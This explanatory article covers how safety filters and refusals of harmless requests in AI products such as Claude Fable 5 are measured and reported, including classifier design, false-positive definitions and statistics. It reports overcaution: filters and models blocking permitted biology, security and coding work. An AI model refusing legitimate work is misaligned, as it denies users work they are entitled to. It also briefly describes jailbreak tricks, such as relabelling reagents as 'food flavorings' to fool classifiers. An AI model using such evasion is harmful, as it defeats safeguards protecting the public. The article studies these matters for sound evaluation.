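# Reporting safety-filter changes and refusals of harmless requests in AI system cards

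## Safety filters, refusals and system cards

Companies that offer AI language models to the public usually run automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and intervene when an exchange seems to touch a restricted area such as bioweapons or computer hacking. The filters make mistakes, so some people with harmless questions get no answer, or get one from a weaker model. Developers can also retune a filter after release without changing the model. The main public account of a new model is its system card, which the developer publishes at release to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Because the card is written for launch day, readers may learn little from it about how often ordinary users run into the filters two months later.

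The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. On June 9, 2026, it released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but differ in their safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts for Mythos 5.

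### The path of a request

A chat product puts a system prompt before the user's question. This prompt contains standing instructions to the model from its developer or from the business that built the product, and it can change what the model declines. For example, before Fable 5's release, Anthropic added wording to the default system prompt that instructs the model to withhold specific guidance on illegal drugs, such as doses and combinations, even when the user presents the request as harm reduction.

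The main model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A safety classifier runs alongside it. This is an automated system, separate from the model's answer, that judges whether a request or response falls in a restricted area. It can check the request before the model starts and keep checking the answer as the model writes it. The classifier only produces a verdict. A safety filter is a classifier combined with a rule for what happens when it flags a request or response.

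Most requests are answered, but some meet a model refusal, in which the model itself declines because of its training or instructions. In a block, a safety filter stops the main model from answering, even if the model would otherwise have done so. The product may stop there or pass the request to another, usually less capable, model, which is called fallback. A filter can also make a silent intervention, weakening or altering the response without telling the user. Fable 5 launched with a silent intervention for requests about building frontier AI models, and Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback after a backlash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

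A refusal by the model and a block by a safety filter can look much the same to a user. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that users experience over-cautious filtering "as a model refusing to respond". A developer has to retrain the model or rewrite the system prompt to change what the model refuses, but can change what the filter blocks by adjusting the filter. Because refusals and blocks have different causes, a low refusal rate is no evidence of a low rate of blocks.

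What happens after a block also depends on how the user accesses the model. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a blocked Fable 5 request goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), which may give a weaker answer, and the user sees which model answered. Anthropic explains in the card that when programmers call Fable 5 from their own software, a blocked request stops and they receive a reason and a category, unless they have opted in to Anthropic's fallback or built their own.

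OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, according to its guide for developers. When a user may be breaking its policies, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, then either release the text or stop the request before any of it appears. An organization that repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and can lose access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. OpenAI blocks an individual end user's identifier for a high-confidence violation and says it cannot currently unblock one, so a mistaken block affects the user much more than a single refusal would.

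### The two-stage classifier

A capable classifier that reads every exchange in full uses a lot of computing power. Anthropic's first published design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), relied on a "constitution", a written set of rules on what the classifier should stop and what it should let through. It added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. That design checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who persuaded the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Checking the answer together with the question made the system less vulnerable to such attacks, but used about 50% more computing power than the earlier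 design.

Splitting the work into two stages brings the cost down. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works this way, Anthropic writes in the system card. First, a probe screens all traffic by looking at the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe is a very small piece of arithmetic. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues built, it estimates at each token the probability that the exchange is harmful:

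p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations, W and b are weights and an offset learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that it adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one of Google's open models, compared with roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate language model.

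The second stage is a separate language model, trained as a classifier, that checks only what the probe has flagged. Its score is then combined with the probe's. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, with both scores taken before conversion to probabilities.

With this design, the first stage can tolerate more false alarms on harmless requests, because a false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, which the user need never know about. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which the filter scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so only about one escalated exchange in 110 would have been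 blocked. The probe's false alarms probably affect some users more than others, since the researchers also found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The system covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and other areas, so these figures can't be used to estimate Fable 5's block rate.

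OpenAI has also used two tiers. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, it describes a fast classifier that determines whether content relates to biology, followed by a check that takes more compute.

### Errors and thresholds

A filter's decision on a request can turn out in four ways.

| | Classifier fires | Classifier does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | True positive: the filter stops it | False negative: it gets through |
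| Harmless request | False positive: the filter stops it anyway | True negative: the user gets a normal answer |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, calculated as false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives.

Classifiers of this kind produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold at which the filter acts. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. At a high threshold, the filter blocks 80 of the harmful requests and 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 2,000 of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore stops 15 more harmful requests but also blocks 1,900 more harmless ones, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 2%. More than 95% of the blocks now fall on harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more common.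 Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Some false positives have little to do with the subject of the request. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns programmers that the company's weapons filter can flag git commit hashes, the strings of characters that label each saved change to code. These hashes resemble the encodings people use to sneak requests past a filter.

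The table also depends on a prior decision about what counts as harmful. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use: prohibited (ransomware, for example), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign (debugging, installing patches). "Dual use" means that an activity can help attackers or defenders. Anthropic classes penetration testing, in which a security professional breaks into a client's systems with permission, as high-risk dual use. It expects to block this use until it has better ways of giving access only to people it knows to be trustworthy.

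A penetration tester's harmless request that gets blocked is a false positive under the definition in the table. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), however, defines false positives as cases where a classifier fires on "out-of-scope content". Professional virology is in scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's question is a correct result under that definition. Two developers could therefore publish very different false-positive rates for the same filter on the same traffic without either miscounting.

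### The safety margin

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are likely benign, a band it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get past. In cybersecurity, the margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category and some plainly benign work. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin "much larger than in any prior launch", and it initially blocked almost every biology query. A reporter at Understanding AI cited the question "What is protein?", put to Fable 5 the day after launch, as an example of how strict the filters were.

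Anthropic gives three reasons for the margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also makes jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get around safeguards, less effective, because many of them shift the filter's threshold only slightly, and the extra requests that then get through are probably harmless. Finally, Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, including for the many people who never ask about biology.

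The wider margin burdens people with ordinary reasons to ask, and Anthropic concedes that they would find it frustrating. It is hard to judge from outside whether the margin prevents enough harm to justify this, but the system card contains some evidence. Anthropic tested an automated attacker on a series of short hacking tasks. The attacker got Opus 4.8, with that model's usual filters, to complete 57% of them, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Because the test compares two whole sets of safeguards, it doesn't show how much of this large difference comes from the wider margin and how much from a better-trained classifier.

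### Why a filter can change when the model does not

Nothing in this design ties the filter to a model release. The threshold is a setting. The second-stage classifier is a model in its own right, and the developer can retrain the probe on the same activations while the main model's weights stay as they are. (Moving a probe to a different model is harder. For a public contest to break the filters on Opus 4.8, Anthropic trained a new probe on that model, and it cautioned that the result was similar to Fable 5's defenses and not identical.)

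Anthropic revised Claude Fable 5's biology filter over several weeks in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, developed new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research. The product's name stayed the same throughout. By August, Opus 5 handled blocked biology requests, which had gone to Opus 4.8 at launch.

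Anthropic warned in the system card that it updates system prompts and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, and it called the card's safety results for Fable 5 a "point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026". OpenAI likewise tells developers that its enforcement criteria may change with real-world usage or new model releases. A model's name identifies only the model in a deployed configuration, which is the combination of model, filters, fallback model and system prompt that a given group of users gets on a given date.

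### System cards and their readers

The system card grew out of the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed as a standard way to report a machine-learning model's performance and intended uses. The model card was meant to help practitioners track a model's performance over time, software developers design products around its limits, and people affected by a model pursue remedies.

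Documenting only the model was not enough for companies that build on it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises across the whole chain from data to model to product. That chain includes the safeguards around the model, and a business that offers its customers a chatbot has to deal with them even if the documentation omits them.

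Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model release, and separate Risk Reports, on their own schedule, that cover all its models and mitigations. The Fable 5 card runs to more than 300 pages and covers two products. Anthropic decides test by test whether to evaluate Mythos 5, to show what the underlying model can do, or Fable 5, to show what the public gets. The benchmark scores for hacking ability come from Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, which is useful to a government or safety researcher who wants to know how dangerous the model could be. A security firm thinking of building on Fable 5 needs to know how the filtered product behaves. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests (in 407 of 410 attempts on one exploit-writing benchmark), which leaves Fable 5 performing about as well as Opus 4.8. But all of those tests consist of work that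 the filters are supposed to stop, so the results don't show how often the filters would block the firm's routine debugging.

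## Counting blocked requests in live use

A developer can use its production logs to count how often its filters block harmless work, such as a security firm's routine debugging. These logs record real requests and what happened to each. Deciding what to count takes judgment, and two analysts who decide differently can get figures from the same logs that differ by a factor of ten.

### What the logs record

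Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain to programmers how a block appears in the data Anthropic's servers return. The response has the stop reason "refusal" whether a classifier blocked the request or Fable 5 itself declined. Another field gives the category of the classifier that fired, such as cybersecurity or biology. If that field is empty, the programmer can't tell which safeguard, if any, was responsible. Counting every "refusal" therefore mixes classifier blocks with the model's own refusals.

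Automatic fallback also affects the count of blocked requests. When a programmer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback and Opus 4.8 answers a request that Fable 5's filter blocked, the response looks like a normal answer with a marker where the models switched. The stop reason "refusal" appears only if Opus refuses too. Later turns in the conversation go straight to Opus, with no new block and no marker. Bricken and colleagues advise programmers to rely instead on the usage record, which lists the models that worked on each turn.

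Suppose the filter blocks a request on turn 3 of a 12-turn conversation, and Opus, the weaker model, answers from that turn on. An analyst would count zero refusals, one block, or ten answers from the weaker model, depending on which they measure.

Retries raise the count of blocked requests. The text that set off the filter stays in the conversation, so resending the request to Fable 5 sets it off again. A user who presses "retry" four times can produce five blocks from one question. To avoid this, a developer can count only the first block for each question, as long as it tells readers so.

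The number of turns that the weaker model answered is closer to what users lose than the number of blocks, which measures the filter's behavior. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, provides some evidence on the size of the loss. On one benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the difference is only a rough guide.

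A count of fallbacks also misses some blocks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of its apps can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation instead of triggering a fallback.

### Requests, sessions and users

A developer can express the same blocks as a share of requests, sessions or users. A share of requests gives the most weight to the heaviest users, including automated coding tools that send many requests for one task. A share of sessions better reflects how often a filter interrupts a piece of work, but it depends on how the developer divides use into sessions. A share of users means little without dates, because it rises with the length of the period: someone who isn't blocked this week may be blocked the next.

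Counts of blocked requests don't capture lasting penalties well. When OpenAI blocks an end user's identifier, that person may stop sending requests and so disappear from later counts.

Anthropic's estimate of one safeguard's effect is much larger as a share of the affected organizations' requests than as a share of all traffic. In the original Fable 5 system card, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic estimated that the silent safeguard on frontier AI development affected about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". Fortune (2026) reported the share of traffic, which sounds negligible. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, it would have affected 3%.

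Anthropic made this estimate before release, for a version of the safeguard that it replaced within days. When Anthropic announced the change, a spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, so the 0.03% estimate can't be applied to the visible version.

### Block rate, false-positive rate and precision

Once the developer has settled on an event and a unit, it can calculate several different rates. Write TP for true positives, FP for false positives, TN for true negatives and N for the number of all requests:

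block rate = (TP + FP) / N

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is the share of blocks that fall on harmful requests.

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, for a total of 10,940. The block rate is 1.09% and the precision is 8.7%. A developer could truthfully report that the filter allows 99% of harmless requests, even though about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

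Precision depends on the traffic as well as the filter. If only 100 of the million requests are harmful, the same classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, and precision drops to 0.9%, even though a harmless request is no more likely to be blocked than before. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare two products, or one product at two dates, unless the developer also estimates how common harmful requests were.

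The block rate is more useful than it may look. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the false-positive rate. Then:

block rate = π × c + (1 − π) × f

This is a weighted average of c and f. As long as the classifier blocks a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones, f can't be higher than the block rate, so the block rate puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate without anyone having to read the requests. When harmful requests are rare, that limit is close to the true value (1.09% against 1% in the example). The block rate doesn't measure precision, though, because a filter that blocks 1% of requests could be stopping only attackers or only students.

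### "More than 95% of sessions"

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that according to its early data "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". The safeguards therefore triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the share of requests they stopped could be different because a session can include several requests.

If each request has the same probability p of a block, and blocks are independent of one another, the share s of sessions with at least one block in n requests is:

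s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for p gives p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n). If s is 5% and sessions have 20 requests, p is 0.26%, or about one request in 390. The session length is an assumption, and p is sensitive to it. It would be 1.0% for sessions of five requests and 0.05% for sessions of 100.

Independence is a worse assumption. A virologist's requests are mostly about virology, so someone who has one request blocked is much more likely than average to have another blocked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions include a block, and each session has 20 requests. If each of the 50 includes exactly one block, the filter has blocked 50 of 20,000 requests, or 0.25%. If the 50 sessions all belong to biologists and security staff and the filter blocks everything they send, it has blocked 1,000 requests, or 5%. The session figure is consistent with any rate between these two. Assuming independence gives a rate near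 the bottom of this range, and the true rate is higher if blocks cluster.

In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back. This limits the number of blocks in one session but increases the number of weaker answers. If the block comes at a random point in a 20-request session, Opus answers an average of 10.5 requests, including the blocked one. If 5% of sessions fall back to Opus, it would answer about 2.6% of all requests, ten times the 0.26% that the filter blocked.

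The average can also be low when the product barely works for some people. Suppose that 4% of sessions are about biology and that 90% of these fall back, while 1% of all other sessions do. The overall share is then 4.6%, which fits Anthropic's statement. These numbers are invented but plausible, given how broad the biology filter was at launch.

Fable 5 launched with a silent safeguard that weakened answers without switching models, so the sessions it affected would have counted as free of fallback. Sessions in which the model itself declined to answer would have counted the same way.

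Finally, Anthropic published the figure in June, on the day of release, so the sessions presumably came from early-access customers and testers, who may not use the model as the public does. The filters have also changed since then. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, after US export controls had forced it to suspend the model, it added a cybersecurity classifier that it said flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. In August it narrowed the biology filter. The first change would raise the total and the second would lower it, but the June figure can't show which had the larger effect.

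### Production figures from the classifier papers

Anthropic's research papers come closer to giving a rate per request, though they concern earlier systems with narrower coverage. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations from free and Pro users.

Anthropic's 2025 post about the paper described the increase as not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain a difference of this size in a sample this small. For example, two separate samples of 5,000 with refusal rates near 1% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points on the difference between them. The result is evidence against very large increases, but only weak evidence that the classifiers have no effect on harmless users. In a service with millions of conversations a day, an increase of even a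 third of a percentage point would affect thousands of people.

In a later post, Anthropic described the result as a rise in refusals "on harmless queries". The researchers had randomly sampled conversations rather than queries, and some of those conversations may have been harmful. The practical difference is probably small, since few conversations are harmful. Still, someone who read only the post could mistake an increase in refusals across all traffic for an increase in the false-positive rate.

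The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the successor system in their shadow deployment is a share of queries. By the ceiling described above, the system's false-positive rate on harmless queries was therefore at most about 0.05%. Because the filter did not act on its scores, users had no blocked questions to retry, reword or abandon, so the figure measures the classifier without the effects of those reactions. A live count on the same traffic would include them.

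Refusals fell almost eightfold between the papers, from 0.38% of conversations to 0.05% of requests, but part of that drop could come from the change of unit. If the 2025 conversations had five requests each and the extra refusals were independent, 0.38% of conversations would correspond to about 0.08% of requests. The two systems also ran on different traffic, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though the design changes give good reason to think the refusal rate did improve.

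A comparison with Fable 5 needs the same care, because its figure is 5% of sessions and the other is 0.05% of queries. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 0.05% of queries would affect 1.0% of sessions. Fable 5's rate would then be about five times as high, not the hundred times that a direct comparison of the percentages would give. A fivefold gap is unsurprising because Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects.

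### Estimating false positives from samples

The block rate is an upper limit on the rate of mistaken blocks. To estimate the actual rate, people have to read some of the requests and decide which were harmless. Sampling blocked and allowed requests separately, then weighting each group by its true size in the developer's logs, works much better than sampling all traffic at random. In the invented example, a random sample of 400 requests would include only about four blocked ones.

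Suppose that reviewers read 400 of the 10,940 blocked requests and judge 365 of them harmless, which is a share of 91.25%. For a share q in a random sample of n, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

This gives 88.5% to 94.0%. Applied to all the blocks, that range means about 9,680 to 10,290 were harmless. Dividing by the roughly 999,000 harmless requests gives a false-positive rate of 0.97% to 1.03%. Four hundred labels are enough to estimate the rate this closely because the developer already knows how many requests the filter blocked.

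That interval assumes the sampled requests are independent, so clustering is a problem here too. If the 400 blocks came from only 40 users, ten from each, they would carry less information than 400 blocks from 400 users. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests from each user and ρ is the correlation between labels for the same user. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 labels give about as much precision as 73 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 85% to 98%. Taking one blocked request per user avoids the problem but measures something slightly different, since a person with one block then counts as much as a person with 50.

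The allowed requests are much harder to study. In the example, the filter lets through 50 harmful requests among 989,060, or about one in 20,000. Reviewers who read 400 allowed requests will almost certainly find nothing harmful. When a sample of n contains no cases, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3/n, here 0.75%, or more than 7,000 missed requests. To lower the limit to the true 50, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 requests and find none harmful. Reviewers also make errors. If they wrongly marked even 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, they would report nearly 1,000 false misses across all the allowed requests, about 20 times the real number.

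With a two-stage classifier, harmful requests that were allowed are probably more common among those that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared than in the rest of the allowed traffic. A developer can therefore sample that small group heavily and the rest lightly, and weight the results accordingly. Harmful requests that the probe missed are still in the lightly sampled traffic and are as hard to find as before.

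This matters less for a developer interested only in harmless users. The false-positive rate depends mainly on the blocked sample, because almost everything in the allowed group is harmless. A developer can therefore have a good estimate of how often it blocks harmless requests but a poor estimate of how much harm it misses.

### Privacy, intent and disagreement

Reviewers can only label what the developer has kept. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' cloud platforms. It listed finding and reducing false positives among the reasons. It says that it logs every instance of human access and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Retention makes sampling possible, but it somewhat reduces the privacy of customers who would have preferred no retention.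 If the developer changes its definition of "harmless" in the autumn, it will have deleted most of the requests it sampled in the summer, so it can't relabel them and recalculate the earlier figure under the new definition.

Reviewers may need to see the whole context of a blocked request. Anthropic explains that Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. A reviewer who sees only the last message may find it harmless and not know why it was blocked. Showing the reviewer the whole context makes the label more reliable but intrudes more on the user's privacy.

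Even then, the intent may be unclear, because a penetration tester and a criminal hacker can type the same words. One solution is to let reviewers answer "can't tell" and to publish the rate both with and without those cases.

Anthropic has also been inconsistent about whether deliberate blocks of harmless requests in the safety margin count as false positives. In August, it described the remaining false positives as very low-risk requests that fall within the margin, so these blocks count. In its system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, it defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which, read literally, would exclude them. The card states that Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and also that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. Both can be true, but users can't tell from this whether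 a harmless request in the margin is now more or less likely to be blocked.

Definitions can affect the estimate more than sampling error does. The reviewers judged 365 blocked requests harmless, but on a second look the intent behind 65 of them might be unclear. Of the other 300, 200 fall in the safety margin and 100 lie outside it. With the number of harmless requests fixed at 999,000, the same labels then support three estimates.

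| Blocks that count as false positives | Number in sample of 400 | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless, outside the safety margin | 100 | 0.27% |
| All clearly harmless | 300 | 0.82% |
| All clearly harmless, plus unclear intent | 365 | 1.00% |

The highest estimate is almost four times the lowest, while the sampling error was about ±3% of the estimate. A developer that publishes one of these rates without its definition omits the information readers most need to interpret it.

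Reviewers will also disagree with each other, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can make their labels look more reliable than they are. If two reviewers each label 90% of blocked requests harmless at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the same reviewers agreed on 90% of cases, they would score a modest (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For subjects such as virology, specialists would probably settle disputed cases better than a majority vote among general reviewers.

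Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks through a feedback button. These reports can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, but they can't replace a sample. Users who report blocks aren't typical of everyone who is blocked, and many blocked users will just go elsewhere, so the number of reports doesn't show how often mistaken blocks happen.

### Breakdowns by subject, language and product

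An overall rate is of little use to someone who works in one subject. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran its benchmarks on Fable 5 with Anthropic's fallback enabled, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares the scores with what they would be if every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. These results come from test questions, not live traffic, but live averages can hide the same kind of difference between subjects.

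To calculate rates by subject, a developer must sort the allowed requests by subject as well as the blocked ones. The category field in the logs shows how many blocks came from the biology classifier, but not how many biology requests went through. In the invented example, suppose that 20,000 of the million requests are harmless biology questions and that 8,000 of the 9,990 false positives are among them. The false-positive rate is then 40% for biology, compared with 1% overall.

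Anthropic evidently measures something like this. It says on its help page that, as of September 2026, false-positive rates were lowest for the filters on biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one) and frontier AI development, but it doesn't give the rates. The ranking already affects what some users pay, because Anthropic now charges for requests that these filters block before any answer appears, but not for requests blocked at that stage in other categories. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

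The page that gives the low false-positive rate for biology also advises against using the model for professional biology research. These are compatible because the definition in Anthropic's August post doesn't count blocks on dual-use research as false positives, so a vaccine laboratory could be blocked often without raising the rate. Publishing a block rate for each subject next to the false-positive rate would let the laboratory see how often biology requests are blocked before paying for the product.

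Anthropic notes in the system card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A classifier's accuracy may vary too, because its training examples are likely to be more plentiful in some languages than in others. A problem in a less common language would barely change the overall block rate. If a language makes up 1% of traffic and 5% of requests in it are blocked, those blocks add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. Reviewers need to read the language well, or they will add errors of their own.

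Differences between products come partly from their design. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a main agent can hand parts of a job to sub-agents. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a filter stops a sub-agent, only that sub-agent moves to Opus. A session in which one of 12 sub-agents moved to Opus counts as a fallback session, just like a chat in which Opus took over from the first question. Products can also run different filters under the same model name. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and platform on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so a single figure for that period could mix two versions of the filter.

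If a developer divides the data too finely, some groups will be too small to give a useful rate, and a published count could identify a single laboratory. For example, virology questions in Icelandic through one cloud service might number only a few dozen a month. Merging small groups helps with both problems, as does counting over a longer period if the filter stays the same throughout.

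## Testing with harmless prompts

Only the developer has the production logs needed to count live blocks, but anyone with an account can send a product harmless prompts and measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share that go unanswered. The tester knows in advance that every prompt is harmless, which avoids most of the problems of labeling live traffic. However, the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester picks, so two June 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5 could both be right even though their over-refusal rates were 0.01% and 36%.

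### Choosing the prompts

A good test set includes some clearly harmless prompts, such as algebra problems. A product should answer nearly all of them, so failures suggest that the filter is far too strict or the test is faulty. The set also needs harmless prompts close to a restricted subject, such as school biology questions for a filter aimed at bioweapons. These show whether the classifier can distinguish ordinary work from the work it is supposed to stop. The tester should report the two groups separately, since a combined rate can change with the mix of prompts.

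Prompts near a restricted subject are harder to choose. Textbook questions are fairly safe because the answers are already in print. Closer to the boundary, whether a block is a mistake depends on the developer's policy, as with the vaccine researcher's virology question. Anthropic reports that ALICE, an outside firm that tested safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, found inconsistent blocking of borderline dual-use requests. Sending each borderline prompt several times, in several wordings, helps show how much of a result is due to chance.

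The number of prompts limits how low a failure rate a test can support. By the 3/n limit from the previous section, a tester needs about 300 prompts without a failure to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. To make either claim for each subject separately, the tester needs that many prompts per subject.

Tests with harmless prompts and tests with harmful prompts are only informative together. A filter that never fires gets a perfect score on harmless prompts. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreaks, but a product that refused everything would get the same result.

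### The comparison model and the context

Sending the same prompts to a second model through the same software helps locate the cause of a failure. If both models fail on a prompt, the prompt or the software may be the cause. The ideal comparison is the same model without its filters, because any difference must then come from the filters. For Fable 5 that would be Mythos 5, which few people outside Anthropic can use. Most testers therefore have to compare Fable 5 with a different model, such as Opus 4.8, and can't completely rule out that a difference comes from the models rather than the filters.

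Testers also have to control the files and stored memories that the classifier reads along with the prompt. *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, from a little-known site called The Executive Brief, describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". If this one user's unconfirmed account is accurate, something other than the greeting probably triggered the filter, and a tester using his computer would have measured the effect of that trigger instead of the effect of the prompts. Using a fresh session for each prompt, with no files or memories loaded, reduces this risk.

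### Scoring the answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a program can check whether the product returned a letter. With open questions, a person or another language model has to decide whether a vague or heavily hedged reply counts as an answer. Many testers use a separate category, partial refusal, for replies that address only part of the request.

Fallback makes scoring more complicated. Let N be the number of harmless prompts, R the number the main model refuses, B the number a filter blocks, and B′ the number of blocked prompts that the fallback model also fails to answer. There are then two possible over-refusal rates:

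strict rate = (R + B) / N

lenient rate = (R + B′) / N

The strict rate measures how often users don't get an answer from the model they chose, and the lenient rate measures how often they get no answer at all. The fallback model will usually answer harmless prompts, so the lenient rate can stay close to zero even if the filter fires often. The lenient rate may be enough for someone with a simple question that the weaker fallback model can handle, but a company that pays more for Fable 5 because Opus isn't good enough needs the strict rate.

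### Public benchmarks

Researchers were measuring over-refusal before separate filters became a large part of the problem. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A typical harmless prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its original system prompt, and far fewer without it.

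People wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, which kept the set small. For OR-Bench (2024), Cui and colleagues had language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then used other models to remove any that remained harmful. This gave them about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a harder subset of about 1,000. Among the models they tested, those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. FalseReject, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories and comes with model answers, so developers can use it both to test models and to train them to refuse less.

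These benchmarks mostly test whether a model refuses harmless prompts because of suspicious wording. They are poorly suited to testing a filter like Fable 5's biology filter at launch, which reacted to a prompt's subject. A product could answer every question about killing a Python process and still block one about photosynthesis. Public prompts can also end up in training data, so a model may do well on a benchmark without getting better at judging new prompts.

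Running a model benchmark on a whole product is also difficult because the result depends on how the tester's software handles a block. The software might record the block as a refusal, as a technical error that it drops from the results, or, with fallback switched on, as a normal answer. Vals AI avoided this ambiguity in its capability tests of Fable 5 by allowing scores to be calculated both ways, and over-refusal tests need to do the same.

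### The test in Fable 5's system card

Anthropic tests its models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The over-refusal rate in the card is the share of these prompts that the model "declined to engage with". For Fable 5, Anthropic ran the test with the classifiers and the switch to Opus turned on, so the test matches the real product more closely than a test of the model alone.

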